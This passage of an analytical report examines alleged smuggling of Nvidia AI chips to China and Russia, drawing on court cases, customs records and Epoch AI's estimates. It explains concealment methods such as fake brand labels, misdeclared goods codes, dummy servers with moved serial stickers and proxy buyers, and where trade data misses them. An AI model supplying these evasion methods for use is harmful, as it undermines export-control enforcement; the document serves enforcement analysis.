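Prosecutors have also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that each conspired independently with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong dates the start of the alleged conspiracy to November 2023, within weeks of the US tightening its controls that October.

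Intermediaries allegedly bought the GPUs by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries where no licence was needed. The hardware then went to US warehouses, including one in New Jersey that Gong's company managed. Workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. The export paperwork listed the goods as "computer parts", according to Fox 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*.

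The label and the paperwork were more convincing together. An officer who opened a box declared as "computer parts" and found an Nvidia H100 could look it up in a minute and see that it needed a licence. If the label showed an unknown brand, the officer would see circuit boards that matched the description and have no product to look up.

The description "computer parts" is more accurate than it seems, because accelerator boards normally fall under the HS code for computer parts. An honest exporter might use almost the same words, but they omit the boards' performance, which determines whether they need a licence. If the exporter also enters a false control classification, an officer can discover this only by identifying the board.

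An undercover agent watched employees change the labels in New Jersey, which led to the seizure of more than $30 million of GPUs, according to Awesome Capital. In February 2025, BIS investigators had already seized a shipment of GPU baseboards, the large circuit boards that hold a server's accelerators, in Atlanta. CyberScoop reports that its shipping information was incorrect and misclassified. In this case the government caught a false description at the border, but it is unclear whether officers noticed the paperwork first or already had a tip.

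Yuan allegedly managed inspections. Newsio (2025) reports that Yuan recruited inspectors to work for the Hong Kong logistics company and told them to conceal that the goods were going to China. Yuan also allegedly helped devise cover stories to get shipments released when the authorities detained them.

### Pleas and disputed evidence in Houston

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set sentencing for 18 February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2025). Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China, so the relabelling is still an allegation against Gong, although Hsu's guilty plea establishes that smuggling took place.

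On the day the department announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, which gave the defendants an unusual argument. The H200 was one of the two chips the network had allegedly smuggled. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House communications about chip policy. Liz Cannon, a former Justice Department official, suggested in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that a Commerce licensing officer might have to testify that the president's remarks had not changed the rules. Hoyt withdrew the order in June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

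Hoyt's order concerned what prosecutors had to disclose. EconoTimes also mentions a decision that excluded key evidence in one of the five US prosecutions it reviewed, but does not identify the case or the evidence. Losing evidence could seriously damage any of the five cases, because they rely much more on messages, searches and bank records than on customs data.

### A $2.5 billion customer

Janford and Hao Global were small companies that had to get hardware from larger ones. In the Super Micro case, two of the people accused of deceiving the company were its own senior staff. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

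The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them to Company-1 through its facilities in Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

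Super Micro's compliance staff had to approve the allocation of servers to Company-1. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly prepared false documents and messages to make Company-1 look like the end user. Compliance officers normally rely on sales colleagues to know the customer, so the alleged involvement of a co-founder and a general manager would have removed one of the seller's main safeguards.

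The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, or roughly 6,000 machines at $400,000 each. Prosecutors give a separate figure for diverted servers only from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of US-assembled servers allegedly went to China. At the same price, that is nearly 1,300 servers. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers". If fewer than 1,000 were sent in those weeks, they were worth more than $510,000 each on average.

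Those weeks ended around the 15 May deadline for the AI diffusion rule. Shipments to China already needed a licence, but if Company-1 rushed to take delivery before the deadline, it would have had more servers to send on.

The conspirators used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme from compliance staff and US authorities. These messages directly contradict the end-user documents. Prosecutors in the Georgia case over failed orders for Thailand also rely on messages. According to Fortune (2026), Stanley Yi Zheng reassured another defendant in a text, now in the court record, that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

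### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

After a pass-through company has sent the servers on, the seller or the US government may ask to see them. The Super Micro defendants allegedly hid that the servers were gone by filling the warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which were physical replicas that did not work.

Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw dummies and that the real machines were already in China. At $400,000 each, 2,107 real servers would have been worth about $840 million. According to EconoTimes' account of the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

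The US Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection. On 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others preparing the warehouse. They unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro boxes. Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

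The stickers mattered because Super Micro knows which serial numbers it sold to Company-1, and an inspector can compare them with the numbers in the warehouse. But someone can move a sticker from one machine to another. An inspector who tried to switch on each server and read the serial number stored in its electronics would have discovered the replicas at once, because they could not start.

If nobody declared the servers' departure, trade statistics would look the same as if Company-1 had kept them. An analyst who suspected diversion might ask for an inspection, but the inspectors would find the dummies, which looked like the missing servers.

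According to China Economic Review, Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The first three counts match the March 2026 charges, and the obstruction count is new. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sun is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

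Sun's plea gives prosecutors a participant who can explain the recordings and messages. It also gives Sun a reason to help them, which defence lawyers will surely point out to a jury. The plea does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports, and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in March that the defendants' actions broke its policies.

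### Megaspeed and a buyer behind the buyer

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, and alleges diversion on behalf of Megaspeed, a large Singapore buyer of Nvidia hardware, and its customers. Shao allegedly financed server purchases, coordinated shipments to China and used several companies to hide who the servers were for. One of these Megaspeed customers was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press and the Justice Department.

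A buyer can get around a refusal by having another company place the order. Super Micro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Super Micro would not sell to Megaspeed directly because it was unable to get through compliance. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

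If that is true, the Japanese company was standing in for Megaspeed, which was itself allegedly buying for customers in China. A compliance officer who checked the Japanese company against a list of blocked names would have found no match, even if the list included Megaspeed. The hold could work only if someone also asked why a company in Japan needed more than 1,000 servers and where the money came from.

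Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. The following month, according to the indictment, Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and suggested a quick order of 256. Liaw's messages are again the main public evidence of who was behind the orders. Inquisitr does not say whether the Japanese order or the one for 256 servers went ahead.

Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three conspiracy counts, covering export controls, smuggling and defrauding the United States. Shao is a fugitive who investigators believe is in China. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed in this indictment. The company says it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips.

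### Which falsifications would change a trade statistic?

Most of these lies would not change the published figures, because the figures don't include the details that the smugglers falsified. The table covers cases where the exporter declares the correct value and quantity.

| Falsification | Effect on published trade figures |
|---|---|
| False buyer or end user | None, since national totals contain no company names |
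| Invented brand | None, since HS codes don't depend on brands |
| Accelerator boards described as "computer parts" | None, if the exporter uses 8473.30, the usual code for boards |
| Complete servers described as parts | Value moves from 8471.50 to 8473.30 |
| False destination | Exports to China appear as exports to another country |
| Unmarked boxes | None, unless the declaration is also false |
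| Dummy servers and moved stickers | None |

Goods described as "adapter modules" could be harder to find in trade data than goods described as "computer parts", because an exporter might declare adapter modules as network equipment under heading 8517. An analyst who looked only at computers and their parts would then miss them.

Whether a false destination leaves a gap in trade records depends on the route. If an exporter in Houston declares GPUs for Malaysia but sends them directly to Hong Kong, the GPUs will be missing from Malaysia's import records, like the European goods supposedly bound for Central Asia. If the GPUs enter Malaysia first, the US export and Malaysian import records for that leg will match.

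In the Super Micro case, the trade data could be accurate for the first two legs, from the United States to Taiwan and from Taiwan to Southeast Asia, because the servers arrived at the destinations listed in the paperwork. Prosecutors have described the boxes used for the last leg but not the customs declarations, so their account does not show whether the statistics recorded that leg.

Janford's 400 A100s would be too few to notice in any country's monthly exports, however they were declared. But Malaysia's exports to China averaged about $3.7 billion a month in 2025, so the $510 million of servers would equal 14 percent of one month's total, or about 7 percent in each of April and May if split evenly between them. An analyst could notice an increase of that size in the figures for computers alone, provided the servers were declared as computers bound for China.

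## What have shipment records caught?

Shipment records usually name the importer, so an analyst can add up everything one company has brought into a country and ask where the goods are now. Journalists have done this with AI hardware at least twice, for Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and for Dell servers in Russia.

The larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, which rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023 and had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Within two years it was the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

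### One consignment to Malaysia

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces a record of one delivery to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The newspaper got the record from ImportGenius, although Malaysia is not on that vendor's published list of countries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 27 June 2024 |
| Importer | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd, Klang, Malaysia |
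| Exporter | Aivres Systems Inc, San Jose, California |
| Goods code | 8471.80 |
| Description | A server model with Nvidia H800 modules |
| Value | $25,416,423 |
| Route | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, by air |

This record includes an air route, a value and a goods code, so it could not have come from the US manifest data on public sale. The description also includes the chip's name. Speedmatrix had little reason to hide the H800, since a company without a Chinese parent could legally import it into Malaysia.

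The reporters could check each entry. The importer's address was a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. The exporter, Aivres, is the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to the corporate data firm WireScreen. The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023, but Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips because it is a California company. The goods code was 8471.80, which Lennart Heim had picked out in the national figures. An analyst who searched only for complete servers under 8471.50 would have missed the delivery.

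Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, together worth nearly $2 billion. US officials were suspicious long before the newspaper published its findings. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre because of concerns about how much the company was buying. Three people familiar with the visit said Nvidia hardware there was still in boxes. Boxed servers are easy to show to an inspector and then ship elsewhere, but they are also normal in a data centre that is still being fitted out.

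### 136,000 chips imported, about 86,000 found

In December 2025 Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia's staff had seen at Megaspeed's sites. The import figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the vendor Big Trade Data, according to a summary of the investigation, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each, from 2023 to November 2025.

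The inspection figures came from inventory details that Nvidia had given US officials. According to Bloomberg's report, as quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". That leaves 50,000 GPUs that Megaspeed had imported but Nvidia had not catalogued.

The published figures are not fully consistent. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, yet Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand of them in the data centres. That share would leave fewer than 68,000 older models among the 136,000 GPUs imported, so a catalogue of 86,000 should have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. Perhaps "more than half" refers to value, or the catalogue includes hardware that Megaspeed did not import itself. Either way, most of the missing hardware was probably new. New chips fetch the most on the black market,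 but they are also the most likely to be in storage awaiting installation.

Nvidia says the unaccounted-for GPUs were in storage. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be", and in December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products. An Nvidia official said the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the quantities in storage matched the shortfall. Nvidia has not published a count by serial number, which could settle the matter.

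Later Bloomberg reporting made Nvidia's account harder to accept. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to Stanciuc's (2026) account of that reporting, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia declined to comment on the two operators.

### Nvidia's count of partner sales

Many of Megaspeed's chips came through Nvidia's hardware partners, such as server makers. Nvidia gave US officials a count of these sales, and Bloomberg also found that the count was 50,000 chips too low, Stanciuc reports.

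This shortfall is different from the one in the site checks, though both are the same round number. The site checks concern where Megaspeed's hardware is, while the sales count concerns whether Nvidia knew how much hardware Megaspeed had. The same chips may be involved in both, but no published evidence establishes this, and it would be a mistake to add the two and get 100,000 missing chips.

An incomplete sales count could, however, make an inspection look more successful than it was. If Nvidia's staff checked the data centres against a list that was 50,000 chips short, they could have found every chip on it without looking for the rest. That might explain why Nvidia was so confident in November 2025, though it is only a guess. Customs records are useful because they do not depend on what partners tell Nvidia about their sales.

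### Imports after the sales ban

In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company the next month. By late July, trade records suggested that deliveries of advanced chips had stopped.

Malaysian records then show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million. They would fill about 244 racks of 72 chips each, at $3.2 million a rack. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed since the ban, but so many chips are unlikely to be spare parts.

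The import records show that Nvidia's ban failed to keep new hardware from reaching Megaspeed, but they do not prove that Nvidia broke the ban. They record when machines arrived, not when they were sold, and a partner might have delivered machines made with chips it bought before June. Nvidia's statements are also hard to reconcile with one another. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. It is unclear why Nvidia would mention this if it had banned sales five months earlier.

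### Empty racks and large contracts

Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs, according to a senior Indonesian official who spoke anonymously (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet.

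Unused racks show that the chips were not installed at that site, but they do not show that anyone smuggled them. The private jet is unlikely to have carried most of the hardware. An eight-accelerator server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 50,000 accelerators in such servers would weigh roughly 800 tonnes. Smugglers could save weight by shipping only the boards, but they would still need many flights.

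Megaspeed's internal records support a more ordinary explanation for much of the buying. Reuters reviewed 110 approvals from 2024 and 2025 for contracts worth $13.3 billion for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest contracts involved Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One was for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, or about $3.5 million each. That is close to the price per rack in the November import records, so the systems were probably full racks.

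These were agreements to supply computing power from data centres outside China, which US rules did not fully cover at the time. The documents do not show any hardware reaching China or who ultimately used the computing power. The $13.3 billion can't be compared with the $4.6 billion of recorded imports, because the approvals include deposits, loans and data centre agreements as well as equipment orders.

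Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List on 23 November, so suppliers now need a licence to send it anything subject to US export rules. EconoTimes noted on 1 December that authorities had not established an export-control violation. A week later, prosecutors unsealed the indictment alleging diversion on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

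### Imports minus re-exports minus inspections

The comparison of Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's site checks is a subtraction with one term missing:

unaccounted hardware = recorded imports − recorded re-exports − hardware found on site

The difference between Bloomberg's two figures is 50,000 GPUs (136,000 − 86,000), less any recorded re-exports. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). In December 2025 the ministry had seen no clear evidence of violations, but it now stresses that it has never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) adds that officials are checking whether any re-exports were lawful.

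Re-exports can also cause double counting, because Bloomberg combined the import records of two countries. If a company imports 100 servers into Malaysia and later moves 20 of them to Indonesia, the two countries' import records add up to 120 servers, though only 100 exist. If an inspector found all 100, it would look as though 20 were missing unless the analyst had subtracted the re-exports or removed the duplicates.

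The result also depends on when the inspectors counted and whether the items they counted were real. The table shows how much the result could change. The last two rows use invented numbers for re-exports and dummies.

| Assumption | Calculation | GPUs unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|
| No re-exports and a complete catalogue | 136,000 − 86,000 | 50,000 |
| Nvidia made its catalogue before the November GB300s arrived | 136,000 − 17,544 − 86,000 | 32,456 |
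| The same, and Megaspeed moved 10,000 GPUs from Malaysia to Indonesia | 136,000 − 17,544 − 10,000 − 86,000 | 22,456 |
| No re-exports, but a tenth of the catalogued hardware was dummies | 136,000 − 77,400 | 58,600 |

The subtraction leaves a list of hardware to look for. Some of it may be in a warehouse, and some may belong to a local company that bought it inside Malaysia. If smugglers took the rest out undeclared or under a false description, Malaysia may search for re-exports and find none, even though the chips have left the country.

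The calculation has already strongly influenced estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI tallied public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the missing Megaspeed chips account for 111,000 of them, or nearly two fifths. In its model, Epoch AI treats the Megaspeed evidence as weaker than an indictment and allows for the possibility that none of those chips were diverted to China.

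### Dell servers in Russia

In the Russian case, the records showed the servers arriving in Russia, a restricted destination, so there was no need to infer the shipments from a gap between two countries' trade figures. In October 2024, Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) traced the servers to Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, using data from two commercial vendors, ImportGenius and NBD.

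Shreya exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers worth $300 million to Russia between April and August 2024, according to The Edge Malaysia (2024). The records included specifications for 998 of them, all with H100s. Each server holds eight accelerators, so those 998 would contain almost 8,000 H100s. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported the servers.

The reporters then traced where Shreya's servers had come from. Shipping documents listed Malaysia as the country of origin for at least 834 of them. Indian import data showed 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia between March and August 2024, more than enough to supply Shreya's exports. A Dell subsidiary in India had ordered them, and Dell's Singapore branch had supplied them.

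The two sets of records do not show how the servers passed from Dell's Indian subsidiary to Shreya, because a sale inside India creates no customs record. Without serial numbers, the match depends on the model, the Malaysian origin and the timing. The match is good evidence that servers sold through Dell's normal supply chain reached Russia, but not that Dell knew where they were going.

Dell said it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and that it acts against partners who break its export rules. Shreya did not reply to Bloomberg's requests for comment or to a later invitation recorded in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions* (2024).

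The US government confirmed the basic finding within days. On 30 October 2024 it sanctioned Shreya, one of 275 targets announced in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024). Officials had probably been preparing a package that large before Bloomberg published. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2024), said Shreya had sent Russia hundreds of shipments of technology since 2023, including advanced servers for AI.

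However, OFAC valued the shipments at "tens of millions of dollars", far below Bloomberg's $300 million. At the average price of $270,000 per server implied by Bloomberg's totals, even $99 million would buy only about 370 servers. OFAC may have counted only the shipments it could document, but it did not confirm in its statement the full quantity Bloomberg reported.

Shreya's trade was unusually easy to trace because it was legal in India, which had not joined the sanctions. The company correctly declared the servers under HS code 8471.50 and sent them to a country whose import records could be bought. China's import records are not for sale, so an analyst looking for similar shipments there has to rely on what exporters declare.

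Some exporters to China declare restricted chips openly. C4ADS, a Washington research group, searched Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia GPUs and found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-accelerator server. The total is about 0.3 percent of the value of Megaspeed's recorded imports. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records mentioned the chips, so it would have missed any chips declared as something else.

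### How the prosecuted cases began

Of the eight prosecutions over diverted chips, only the one in Singapore has a publicly confirmed origin, which was an anonymous tip. Announcements and news reports about the others describe plenty of evidence but generally not what prompted the investigations. The table lists the publicly known early leads and checks.

| Case | Known lead or check | Did it start the investigation? |
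|---|---|---|
| Aperia and others, Singapore | Anonymous tip | Yes |
| Flying Tiger and others, Keelung | Customs officers stopped 56 servers | Possibly |
| Hao Global, Houston | BIS seized a misdescribed shipment in Atlanta | Unclear |
| ALX Solutions, California | Export records named freight forwarders as recipients | Unclear |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Georgia | The seller and the chip maker questioned the buyer | Unclear |
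| Liaw and others (Super Micro), New York | BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 | Unclear |
| Lui (Earthmade), California | A conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official of a diversion | Unclear |
| Ho and others, Tampa | Wire transfers from China | Unclear |

A shipping record could have been the first lead in the Keelung, Houston or ALX cases, but no public source confirms this for any of them. The ALX records would have been the easiest to find with a routine search, because US officials can look through export filings for GPUs sent to freight forwarders. However, investigators could just as well have identified ALX another way and pulled its filings afterwards.

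No bank is publicly known to have started a case, but payments became important evidence in several. In a Houston case, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, according to court documents reported by The Wire China. Two days later, Alan Hao Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards containing 2,400 H100s and H200s. The payments linked Hsu's purchase to outside money before the first baseboards were due for collection, when there was not yet an export to record.

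The Megaspeed case is the most likely to have begun with trade data, because officials' early suspicions were about how much the company was buying. Aivres's shipment left from Los Angeles, so BIS should have had a US export filing for it.

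## What do shipping records miss, and how much gets past them?

Even when a server has a US export filing, the filing may not show where the server ended up. There are at least eight ways diverted chips can go unnoticed in national trade totals or shipment records.

| Blind spot | What national totals show | What shipment records show |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful declaration on the first leg | Export and import figures that match | A genuine buyer, but not the hidden customer |
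| Second leg in transit or through a free zone | Possibly nothing in the transit country | Often no import entry there |
| False description at exit | Trade under the wrong code, or at a tiny value | Goods that a search for the chip's name won't find |
| Hand-carried chips | Nothing | Nothing |
| Air cargo | Included | Missing from the US data on public sale |
| Broad HS codes | AI servers mixed with ordinary computers | Sometimes a model name |
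| No serial numbers | Only quantities and values | No way to match one machine's arrival and departure |
| Disappearance after lawful import | An import, as if the server were in use | The same |

### How each blind spot works

A pass-through company has no reason to lie to customs when servers arrive. In the Super Micro case, the servers did reach Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer. The alleged lie was about what would happen to them next, which an import entry doesn't record.

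A forwarder in Kuala Lumpur can issue a new waybill for the second leg, naming a receiver in Hong Kong, while the servers are still at the airport, so Malaysia's trade figures may never include the servers. Goods that pass through a free zone can also go uncounted in countries that leave such zones out of their trade statistics, but Malaysia includes its free zones.

A false export description works because customs officers can open only some crates and use the declarations to choose which. CNAS cites Chinese sellers who described shipments being relabelled as tea or toys. If the smuggler also declares a value that fits the description, almost none of the shipment's real value appears in the trade statistics. An eight-accelerator server weighs about 130 kilograms. Declared as tea at $10 a kilogram, it would add $1,300 to the exporting country's figures instead of several hundred thousand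 dollars.

Chips in a traveller's luggage have no waybill and usually no customs entry. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a Chinese student carried six Nvidia chips home from Singapore in a suitcase. This method is hard to detect, but it can't account for large volumes. At six chips a trip, 280,000 chips would take nearly 47,000 trips, or 128 a day for a year.

Most AI servers travel by air, and commercial shipment data are weakest for air freight. The gaps are uneven, since journalists did obtain Malaysian customs records that included flights. An analyst who finds no shipments in a vendor's database should therefore check whether it covers air freight from the country in question before concluding that there were none.

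Broad HS codes make smuggling hard to detect even when every declaration is honest. Suppose a country exports 1,000 AI servers at $300,000 each and 50,000 ordinary computers at $3,000 each under one code. The average declared value is about $8,800 a unit. If smugglers export another 100 AI servers without declaring them, the average doesn't change. If they instead stop declaring 100 of the original 1,000, it falls to about $8,250, but a few large orders for cheaper computers could cause the same drop.

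Without serial numbers on declarations, a customs service can't tell whether 100 servers leaving a country are the 100 that arrived last month. Nvidia can't reliably supply the missing information. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional committees in December 2026 that the company does not know where all its export-controlled GPUs are, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). He said the chips have no built-in tracking mechanism. Nvidia usually knows who buys its chips from server makers such as Dell, but it may not know who that buyer's customers are.

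Finally, shipping records miss what happens to a server after it clears customs. A company can import a server lawfully and remove it from the warehouse a year later, and no form records the removal, so someone has to inspect the site to find out. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Two of the defendants allegedly got the holds removed and undermined the audits.

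One inspector's findings may also not reach others. According to AsiaOne, Teter called for Nvidia to block Megaspeed in October 2025 because it could not satisfactorily inspect one of Megaspeed's Malaysian sites. Nvidia had previously said its sales ban began in June. It did not tell the US government about the block or automatically notify all its hardware partners, which may help explain how new chips reached Megaspeed in November.

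### Scaling up from known cases

Nobody can count undeclared exports directly, so researchers start with known cases and estimate how many others there are. Epoch AI made two estimates in April 2026, one starting with chips that left the legal supply chain and the other with chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should be similar.

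For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed allegations from indictments and the press, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Three brokers described in the press | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Five smaller cases | 3,800 | 3,500 |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

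The rows don't add up exactly because some figures are rounded. The second column converts each chip to H100s by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI assumed that half of the 80,000 Super Micro chips were B200s. If the rest were as fast as an H100, the total is 80,000 × (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1), or 140,000 H100s. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumed that 80 percent of the chips were B200s, which makes 50,000 chips equivalent to about 110,000 H100s.

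Epoch AI then discounted these numbers because an alleged diversion may not have happened, or the chips may not have reached China. The only explicit figure prosecutors have given for Super Micro servers sent to China is $510 million, but they also allege that most of Company-1's purchases went there. Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it counted between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips. It also assumed that reports in general are about 80 percent accurate.

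The last step allows for smuggling that nobody has reported. Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25 percent, meaning that for every chip in a known case, three others went unnoticed. A rough calculation with the middle of each range shows how the steps combine:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Super Micro, 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, 50% of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
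| Total | 191,000 |
| After allowing for 80% accuracy | 153,000 |
| After dividing by a 25% detection rate | 612,000 |

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values drawn from each range. The median result was lower, at about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate accounts for most of that spread. In the rough calculation, a rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80 percent gives 191,000, which spans nearly the whole interval. Epoch AI gives the range of detection rates as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

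### Where the 25 percent comes from

No one has measured the detection rate for AI chip smuggling, so Epoch AI borrowed rates from research on other offences, 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial deception. It also argues that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender once can find the earlier deals in old invoices and messages.

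The detection rate probably varies with the size of the scheme. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of the known total, and a company that buys billions of dollars of servers attracts more attention than a broker with 60 chips. If large schemes are more likely to be discovered, the share of chips detected will be higher than the share of smugglers caught, and using a 25 percent rate would make the estimate too high. In the rough calculation, the undetected part is about 459,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the size of the alleged Super Micro scheme.

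Cases revealed since April 2026 show that Epoch AI's list was incomplete. It did not include the U.S. Department of Justice's case against Greg Lui, which involves more than $300 million of servers, some ordered in 2024. At the $281,000 per server that Lui allegedly paid for one order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each held eight. If they were all H100s, they would raise Epoch AI's known total by 3 percent. More than 50 cases of this size would be needed to fill the gap between the known cases and the estimate.

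### Counting from the Chinese market

Resellers in China have to advertise to find customers, so journalists can find them too. The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so the sellers are less secretive than the smugglers who supply them.

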